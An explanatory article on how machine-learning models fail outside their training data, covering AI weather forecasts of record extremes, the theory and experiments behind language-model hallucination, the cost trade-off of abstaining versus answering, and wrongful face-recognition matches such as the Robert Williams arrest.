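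A network can sometimes generate events more extreme than any in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates rainstorms as they develop over time. Its developers drew a boundary around the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and removed all 96 storm records beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. For each removed storm, they gave StormGen the initial rainfall and an instruction to produce a storm of the extreme type, and it generated 32 versions. Many of the generated storms went beyond the boundary, towards the longest and most intense of the removed storms.

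StormGen's task was easier than forecasting because it only had to produce plausible storms and was instructed to make them extreme. The boundary was also based on duration and intensity together, so a storm beyond it might be extreme mainly in its combination of the two. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a network cannot produce events more severe than those in its training data.

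### Whether newer weather models do better

Newer AI weather models produce dozens of possible outcomes for each forecast instead of one average, and some of these can break a record even when the average does not. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used the heat records of 2022 to compare two of these models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, which also produces many outcomes.

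| Forecasts | Share of heat records hotter than every forecast outcome |
|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |

The ranges cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. A simple correction fitted to past errors brought the physics-based ensemble level with the AI models on this measure, which means that many of the ensemble's misses came from correctable errors. The AI models still did better than the corrected ensemble on a score that also penalises false alarms.

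Wessel and colleagues found that the ranking again depended on the reference data, with mixed results against ERA5, so they also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models did better at the stations, but 50–52% of heat records were still hotter than every outcome they forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of the AI models' misses may come from local conditions that a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot reproduce.

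Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI models of this newer type further beyond the records. In most comparisons the models beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold, while results for wind were mixed. At two local standard deviations beyond the old heat record, WeatherNext 2's forecasts two days ahead scored 61% better overall than the ensemble's. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, as the ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 occasions when heat that extreme did occur, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's, but in the 203 cases of equally extreme cold, its error was about half the ensemble's.

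The newer models have also fixed some failures on tropical cyclones but not others. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* In 2025, the network behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But both it and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast period, while the ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

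ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would too. Weak winds therefore don't necessarily mean that a network has failed to extrapolate. The networks also kept the usual link between stronger wind and lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for the network behind WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the European Centre's estimates. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that the two networks' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the Centre's data.

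Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events, though the evidence is narrow. They left out preprints, including the October 2026 results on newer models. With preprints included, the conclusion no longer holds for temperature records in general, but it is still reasonable for the strength of extreme winds.

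### Simple and complex data compared

Failures on images, text and weather differ from the 263.6-centimetre height predicted for the child in where they begin, which way the outputs go and how easily a person can notice them.

| | Data with a few numbers | Images, text and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the training data | Often visible on a graph, and a simple range check catches many cases | No single boundary; it depends on the network and the task |
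| Output far outside | Follows the model's form: a line keeps rising, a polynomial shoots off, a tree stays flat | Often drifts towards the default answer or stays near familiar extremes, with exceptions for scaled or deliberately altered inputs |
| Whether a person would notice | Often, because the value may be impossible | Often not, because the output looks ordinary |

How noticeable a bad prediction is depends on the model as well as the data. The decision tree's 139 centimetres for the child at age 30 is a possible adult height, so it is less conspicuous than the cubic polynomial's −301. Models of complex data can also produce obvious nonsense, as when Google Translate turned a repeated "dog" into a religious prophecy. But when the input is only a few numbers, software can check it. A program that accepts only ages from 4 to 10 would stop every bad prediction in the height example. No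 equally simple rule for pixel values would stop an image classifier from labelling a fox as a dog.

A drift to the default answer reduces harm only if someone notices it and the default is cautious. When a classifier's ten labels were equally common in training, the drift lowers its confidence, and a user who sees the probabilities may suspect a problem. A user whose software displays only the top label won't see the lower confidence. When one label dominated the training data, even the probability looks normal. Suppose a clinic's classifier was trained on pictures of moles, 90% of them harmless, and someone submits a photograph too blurred to judge. If the output drifts fully to the default, the clinic receives "harmless, 90%". It might receive the same output for a clear picture of a harmless mole, so it has less reason to check the input than if a model had predicted something impossible,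 such as a height of −301 centimetres.

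## Why language models invent facts their training text barely covers

Training text often shows a language model what kind of fact belongs in a sentence without containing the fact itself. For example, many training sentences show that a date should follow "was born on". If none of them gives Adam Kalai's birthday, the model can still complete "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, but it has no basis for choosing the right one. Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

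In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the right date is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, each with a different university and year. No title or year was correct.

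A range check would not catch these errors, because the dates are real dates, the universities exist, and the titles sound like computer science. The model just has not learned the link between the person and the fact.

### From predicting words to judging statements

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns to assign a probability to each next word, given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

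p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so training raises the probability of the text people wrote. In later training stages, developers try to make the answers more useful and truthful.

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues worked out which errors to expect after pretraining, even if every training sentence were true. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so they could not prove that all language models make them. Instead, they related generating answers to the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

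Half the test cases in this task are questions with valid answers from the training distribution. The other half are questions with randomly chosen wrong answers. Any language model can serve as the judge if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/K. Here K is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For a birthday, K is 364. The theorem is then

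error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − k/K − δ

where k is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term, δ, compares how often two kinds of answer have a probability above 1/K: the model's own answers and the answers in the training distribution. It is the difference between those two shares.

The factor of 2 arises in both kinds of mistake the judge can make. First, it may reject a valid answer because the model gave that answer a low probability. Valid answers are half the test cases, so doubling the misclassification rate from these rejections gives the share of training answers with low probability. The share of the model's own answers with low probability is the same to within δ. Valid answers with low probability make up at most k/K of the model's answers, and the other low-probability answers are errors. Second, the judge may accept a wrong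 answer because its probability is above 1/K. That answer makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test cases for its question, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Suppose the training text omits someone's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies every valid case, and since those are half of all cases, its misclassification rate is 50%. If the correct date and "I don't know" both count as valid, k is 2, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

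The bound does not constrain a model that always outputs "I don't know". If the training distribution always states a date, δ is 1 for this model, and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If 70% of the model's answers were above the threshold but only 60% of the training answers were, scaling down the high probabilities would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the loss changes under this scaling, so δ should be near zero once training has settled, provided the model can make such an adjustment. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. A model can have a small δ without knowing much, since one that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

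### Facts that appear only once

The theorem becomes more specific for arbitrary facts, which no pattern in other facts can predict. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the whole training set. With at least 99% probability,

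hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher lists 100 birds and 20 are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often a new question will concern a fact that the text lacks.

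Training cannot have depended on the correct answers for those missing facts. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the answers as if someone drew them after training. Judging whether an answer is valid is then no better than tossing a coin, so the misclassification rate is about half the share of missing facts. Doubling that rate gives the hallucination rate.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. That figure leaves out the correction terms, which can be large. If the miscalibration term δ is zero, the full bound is 18% for 100 million training examples, 7.7% for one million, and below zero for 10,000.

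A model's errors may fall on facts missing from its training data rather than on facts it saw once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses only when the answer is missing. Its hallucination rate is at most about s, so the lower bound is close to the best a calibrated model can do in this setting.

National capitals appear many times in ordinary text, so s is close to zero and the bound imposes no real constraint. Language models rarely get capitals wrong. They are also unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they may well misstate the birthday of someone whose only mention is an obituary.

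Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts repeated in the training data and measured how often models hallucinated. They first trained simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. These models predicted each entry from only the one before it, so they predicted the year from the genre alone. Some of their errors probably came from this limit and not from missing facts.

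Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a small part of the training data. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% with little effect on accuracy, which supports the role of δ. In two of the other models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

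### Errors that the bound does not explain

Invented references to books and articles have been a prominent kind of hallucination, but rare facts don't easily explain them. Publications usually appear in several places, such as journal pages and authors' websites, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may invent references because neural networks store information less reliably than a database of titles does.

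A model can also fail because its hypothesis class is too limited. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind". If these are the only choices, it will be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it is trained on.

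Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Such models receive words in pieces, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, and that each fact has a single wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either assumption fails. For example, if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the share of facts seen once will underestimate the error rate.

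A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could return "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The bound applies to calibrated models, and later training can move a model away from calibration. Whether that training leads a model to abstain depends on which answers it rewards, and this is partly influenced by how tests are scored.

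### Learning how to answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this later stage, called fine-tuning, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on questions and desired replies. Some of those questions concern facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. The model can't work out the correct replies, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what replies to such questions usually look like. The paper proposes that the model then guesses in the same way whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

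The idea resembles the drift towards a default answer in image networks, but here the default comes only from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% each for B and C. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the probabilities moved towards 25% each.

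The same method could also teach a model to abstain. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions. It abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the number of "I don't know" answers in training does not explain the first model's behavior.

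Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options was worth (1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 3) = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can change what a model does when it lacks a fact, at least in a 7-billion-parameter model giving short answers. The effect may change as training continues. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

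### Whether written reasoning reaches beyond the training text

DeepSeek-R1's letter count suggests that writing out intermediate steps can overcome some of these failures. But Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that such reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training and fails when a problem departs from them.

Researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzles that involved transforming strings of letters. One operation moved every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate step as well as the answer.

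The models got every puzzle completely right when it used familiar pairs of operations. When training included every pair except the second operation applied twice, they solved only 0.01% of puzzles with that missing pair. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave wrong final answers. In another test, models that had seen the two operations in only one order got every answer right in the opposite order, but with the wrong steps. The order doesn't affect the final string, so the models could reach the right answer by repeating the familiar procedure.

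The paper also proves an upper limit on the error, of the kind that Adcock and colleagues found pessimistic. Such a limit allows for failure on problems very different from the training problems, but it does not show that failure will occur. If the training and test problems do not overlap at all, the limit exceeds the largest possible error, so even perfect answers would be consistent with it. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

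Those experiments are much narrower than ordinary language-model training. Three pairs of operations are little evidence for a general rule about combining operations, and the models quickly learned the missing pair when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns after fine-tuning two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so small size is an unlikely explanation. But the larger models also learned the puzzles from a narrow set of examples. The paper cites research in which training on more detailed reasoning steps substantially improved answers to unfamiliar problems.

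### New theorems and the role of a proof checker

In 2026, language models found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades and that could not have been in the training text. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot efficiently solve even approximately. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes "The Mathocalypse", a post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicts that sceptics will keep dismissing such results as "AI slop" or glorified contest puzzles.

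In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the proof passed several independent checks in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange their training text. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes a more limited claim, that models combine insights from the literature but make no truly new leaps. Even if that is right, Zhao and colleagues' models failed at a simple new combination, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do in mathematics.

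The theorem about facts seen once still holds, because it concerns facts that do not follow from anything else in the training text. A model that has learned valid steps of reasoning can derive a mathematical result from axioms it already has, but it cannot derive Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays.

Mathematics also has an unusually good way to discard failed attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one proof is correct, and a checker can find it. 1,000 random guesses at a birthday have a similar chance, 94%, of including the right date, but there is no way to tell from the guesses alone which one is right.

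Published proofs are selected for success, so they make a model look better than its full record of attempts would. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it received. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company had also tried other major problems without success. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that, for an earlier result, OpenAI probably searched many open problems before finding one its model could solve.

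A checker can select a correct proof only if the model produces one. If a proof required 100 steps with ten choices at each, random guessing would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. OpenAI's October results used about three hours' worth of computing per solution on average, so the model must have been far better than chance at choosing promising steps.

Formal checking also often came after the discovery. For the ten problems that OpenAI announced in August, the model translated each argument into Lean only after finding it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post on a Columbia University mathematics site, quotes OpenAI's dates for a quantum physics proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. The model produced the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October. The models do check their own work during the search, which thezvi notes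 takes up a large part of their reasoning. Formal checking therefore explains much of why the published proofs are more reliable than answers about birthdays, but little of how the models found them.

Lean guarantees only the formal version of a proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not match its Lean code, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. The three manuscripts that OpenAI later withdrew from its October release were all among those without Lean proofs.

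Claims in other fields take longer to check. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics will still need experiments to decide between theories that are equally possible on paper. To check a birthday, someone has to find a reliable record.

The prompt for OpenAI's October problems included an instruction to present a full solution even if a problem was open. Forcing an answer this way mainly wastes computing time when a checker rejects the failed proof, but someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday gets the wrong date if the chatbot invents one and nobody checks it.

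## Why having to answer every question raises the harm

The harm of a wrong answer depends on what a person or a machine does with it, and so does the case for letting a model abstain. If a chatbot invents a birthday, a user who relies on it to settle a bet loses a few pounds, but a user who enters the same invented birthday on a passport form may face weeks of delay.

### When an answer is worth the risk

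Let H be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of abstaining, in the same units, and suppose a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × H on average, while abstaining costs c. Answering is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × H ≤ c, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c/H

This is Chow's rule. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, credit the cost model behind it to C. K. Chow, who published on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.)

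Suppose a phone app gives a 90% chance that a mushroom is a chanterelle. For a walker who only wants to caption a photograph, a wrong name might do 2 units of harm and having to look it up in a book might do 1, so a 50% chance of being right is enough for the app to answer. For someone who plans to eat the mushroom, a wrong name might do 10,000 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 99.99%. The app should answer the walker but not the person who plans to eat the mushroom, although the photograph, the model and the probability are the same. A test that scores an abstention as badly as an error lowers the threshold to zero, so any guess is worth giving.

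Some errors often do more harm than others, and then a single threshold is not enough. In the earlier example, a clinic's classifier returns "harmless, 90%" for a photograph too blurred to judge. Suppose that missing a malignant mole does 100 units of harm, a needless biopsy does 10, and a second look by a dermatologist does 5. With a 10% chance of malignancy, answering "harmless" does 10 units of harm on average, answering "malignant" does 9, and referring the patient does 5. Referral does the least harm whenever the chance of malignancy is between 5% and 50%. If the clinic couldn't refer this patient, its least harmful choice would be the biopsy, which does 9 units of harm on average instead of 5.

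The calculation works only if the 10% is about right. If 99% of the training pictures had shown harmless moles, the model might label the same blurred photograph "harmless, 99%". The expected harm of answering would appear to be 1, and the clinic would send the patient home. Chow's rule depends on the actual chance of being right, but a model provides only its confidence, which is least reliable outside the training range.

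The same difficulty arises when a model predicts a number, with the expected loss replacing (1 − p) × H. Suppose that not knowing the child's height is as bad as an error of 5 centimetres, so c is 25 squared centimetres. At age 30, the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres, which gives an expected loss of about 400, so it should abstain. The straight line's own formula gives a standard error of only about 4.1 centimetres, or an expected loss of about 17. By that figure the line should answer, and its prediction is 263.6 centimetres.

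### What forced answering adds

Suppose that 5% of a model's inputs lie outside its training range. The model errs on 2% of the inputs inside the range and 60% of those outside it. An error costs 100 and an abstention costs 5. If the model answers everything, the average cost per input is

0.95 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 1.90 + 3.00 = 4.90

One input in twenty falls outside the training range, but these inputs cause 61% of the harm. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 95%. It should therefore answer inside the range, where it is right 98% of the time, and abstain outside it, where it is right 40% of the time.

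Now add a detector that rejects 80% of the outside inputs but also, by mistake, 5% of the inside ones. The average cost has three parts:

- errors inside the range: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.805
- errors outside the range: 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 100 = 0.60
- abstentions: (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80) × 5 = 0.4375

The total is 2.84, 42% less than when the model answers everything. The model still answers 91% of its inputs, and its error rate on those is 2.6% instead of 4.9%.

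Rejecting an outside input reduces the loss by 55 on average, from 60 for answering to 5 for abstaining. Rejecting an inside input adds 3. Inside inputs are so common that they make up more than half of the rejections, 475 out of 875 for every 10,000 inputs. The detector still reduces the total loss, because a correct rejection prevents much more loss than a mistaken one adds. If fewer than about one in 300 inputs were outside inputs, the detector would increase the total loss.

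The result also depends on what an abstention costs:

| Cost of one abstention | Answer everything | Use this detector | Use a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | 2.84 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 4.90 | 4.16 | 2.90 |
| 40 | 4.90 | 5.91 | 3.90 |

With this detector, abstaining reduces harm on average only when c is below about 28.5. Chow's rule gives the same figure when applied to the rejected inputs as a group. The model would have got 28.5% of them wrong, so answering one causes an average harm of 28.5. With a perfect detector, which rejects only outside inputs, the limit on c is 60.

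These figures assume that errors and rejections are independent within each group, so that the detector is as likely to reject an outside input that the model would get right as one it would get wrong. This may not hold for real detectors, because an outside input that resembles the training data may both pass the detector and get a confident label from the model. In the worst case, the model gets every outside input that the detector misses wrong, and would have gotten every inside input that the detector rejects right. The average loss is then 3.34. In the best case, the detector catches every error and the loss is 0.44. Even the worst case is better than answering everything, though abstaining would then stop reducing the loss at a c of about 23.

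### When the right answer is not on the list

The calculation so far assumes that the model answers correctly for 40% of inputs from outside its training data. When the list of possible answers does not include the right one, the model has no chance of answering correctly.

When a dog-and-cat classifier reports "dog, 88%", that probability holds only if the animal is a dog or a cat. If 20% of the animals that look like this one are neither, the chance that "dog" is right is 0.88 × 0.80, or about 70%. If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and declining to answer does 20, answering is less harmful only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The reported 88% would therefore justify an answer when declining would do less harm. Across all inputs, a classifier that must choose from its list is wrong at least as often as the right answer is missing from the list, however well it is trained.

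Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested language models on multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) with no right option. They took 1,237 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the option labelled correct. Sometimes another right answer remained. For example, a question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots listed 15:60 as well as the labelled answer, 1:4. They dropped 119 questions that still had a right answer or had doubtful labels, which left 1,118.

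The models could choose a remaining option or write "ABSTAIN". The prompt listed the scoring as 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and instructed the models to abstain if no option was correct.

| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose an invalid option | Chose an invalid option on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
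| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

If the model had been required to answer every question, it would have gotten all of these wrong, so allowing it to abstain removed between 48% and 90% of the errors. Few of the remaining errors are due to a lack of mathematical knowledge, because the last column includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs.

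Some of the invalid choices might have been reasonable gambles. With 4 points for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A model whose result was not among the options might have picked the closest one in case its arithmetic was wrong. But Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points, which change that threshold to 11% and 33%. On the questions that the models had reliably solved, no model's rate of invalid choices varied by more than 1.5 percentage points across the three penalties. Either the models' chances of being right rarely fell between 11% and 33%, or the size of the penalty had little effect on whether they answered.

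The wording of the instructions made a larger difference. On the same kind of question, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and 9.1% when the prompt also told it to abstain if no choice was correct. The study's accuracy figures come from prompts that required a choice, so they do not show how many right answers the models would have given up if they could abstain. GPT-5 and the Gemini models ran at low reasoning settings, and longer reasoning might have reduced their errors.

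The problem probably extends beyond mathematics. On 340 questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time. Those questions had fewer options and covered different material, so the higher rate does not by itself show that other subjects are harder.

### A symbol that does not exist

Language models also choose from a closed list, because at each step they must produce one of a fixed set of tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols). Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has never included a seahorse. In 2025, users discovered that asking ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji could produce a confused reply. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a long reply that repeatedly reversed itself and included assorted emojis, none of them a seahorse.

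The AI researcher Theia Vogel studied the failure with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate signals into token probabilities. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarises Vogel's analysis: the model's later layers build a signal that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", and the last layer then scores every token by how well it matches that signal. In Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), Brian Huang gives a fish emoji as the closest match.

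In a toy version, the model's signal is (1.2, 0.8, 1), where the three numbers stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". Each token also has three numbers, and its score is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A fish emoji at (1, 0, 1) scores 2.2, the word "seahorse" at (1, 1, 0) scores 2.0, and a horse emoji at (0, 1, 1) scores 1.8. Softmax turns these scores into 40%, 33% and 27%. A seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1) would have scored 3.0, well above the others, but since it is not on the list, the other three share all the probability.

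A model that tries to write a seahorse emoji has a fact about Unicode wrong, and its vocabulary contains all the words needed to write that no such emoji exists. This makes it hard to accept Spicker's argument that the model's knowledge of the world is correct here and only its output vocabulary falls short. Other models that also have closed vocabularies have answered correctly. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI did so at the time. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2026), six later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also answered that there is none, although they had access to one another's answers.

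The closed list explains why the model writes a fish instead of a blank, but not why it tried to write a seahorse emoji at all. Vogel's post, quoted in duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), suggests that models may have picked up the belief that the emoji exists from the many people who share it, or inferred it from the other sea animals in Unicode. The error does little harm because the user can see that a fish is not a seahorse.

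### Face searches that always return someone

A wrong answer is much harder to notice when a face search returns a stranger. A fitted network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, and a program compares these with the numbers for stored photographs of people whose names are on file. These "enrolled" people make up the closed list of possible answers.

The operator's settings determine whether a face search can return nothing. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings for police searches: the number of top matches to return and a threshold for how similar two faces must be. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US standards agency, distinguishes two main uses. For "identification", such as checking people against a watchlist, the threshold is high and the usual correct result is an empty list. For "investigation", such as a search with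 a crime-scene photograph, the threshold is zero and the program returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review.

*Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), shows the effect of the threshold on a search that produces eight scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the program returns only the top candidate, but with a threshold of zero, a reviewer may have to look at all eight. If the person in the photograph is not enrolled, every name returned is wrong. NIST therefore puts the false positive rate of a search with a fixed number of candidates at 100%, meaning that every search for someone who isn't enrolled returns at least one wrong name.

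The gap here is in the list of enrolled faces, not in the training data. The network may have been trained on many similar faces and process this one well. Suppose half the people in a police force's photographs are enrolled, and the search ranks the right person first in 99.9% of those cases. The best algorithms NIST tested came close to that rate with good portraits and 12 million enrolled people. The top candidate would still be right only about half the time, and a flawless network would improve that by 0.05 percentage points.

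A threshold helps, but it can reject true matches and let false ones through. At a false match rate of one in a million comparisons, a search through 12 million strangers would produce about 12 false matches, so large databases need stricter thresholds. But strict thresholds lose true matches. NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match. Grother warns that very low-resolution images can also produce high scores for two different people, and a threshold would let those through.

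In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in October 2018. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face-recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives Williams's side. The surveillance pictures were poorly lit, the thief's hat obscured his face, and he never looked directly at the camera. The search returned the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match, but not the one from his current licence.

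The detective then put Williams's current photograph in a six-person line-up. The witness, a security consultant who had not been in the shop that day, compared the six faces with a still from the same video and picked Williams. The detective then got a warrant. Williams, who had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, spent about 30 hours in jail.

If the thief was not in the database, no search could have returned the right name, but a search without a threshold would still have returned someone's. If he was in the database, the quality of the picture could explain the error. Either way, the line-up was a weak check, because the program had selected Williams for his resemblance to the still and the consultant confirmed only that resemblance.

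Detroit settled the case in 2024 for $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). Under the agreement, according to Fortune (2024), police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a photo line-up generated by such a search. They may still treat a result as a lead and look for other evidence. These rules reduce H because a wrong name should now lead to an inquiry rather than straight to an arrest, but they do not require the search to return fewer wrong names.

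### What abstaining costs

When a model abstains, the question still has to be handled. Kalai and Kanade mention human review and a more expensive test as options, and both can give wrong answers. In the worked example, the abstention loss c of 5 might consist of 2 for a reviewer's time and 3 for the reviewer's errors, if the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time and each error still adds a loss of 100. If the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, c rises to 32, and answering everything leads to a lower loss than using the detector.

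Each abstention can also do more harm as the number of abstentions grows. At 10,000 inputs a day, the detector in the example sends 875 to reviewers. A team that can review only 600 a day falls 275 further behind each day. The model would have answered about 625 of the 875 correctly, so reviewers may also get used to approving its answers without looking closely.

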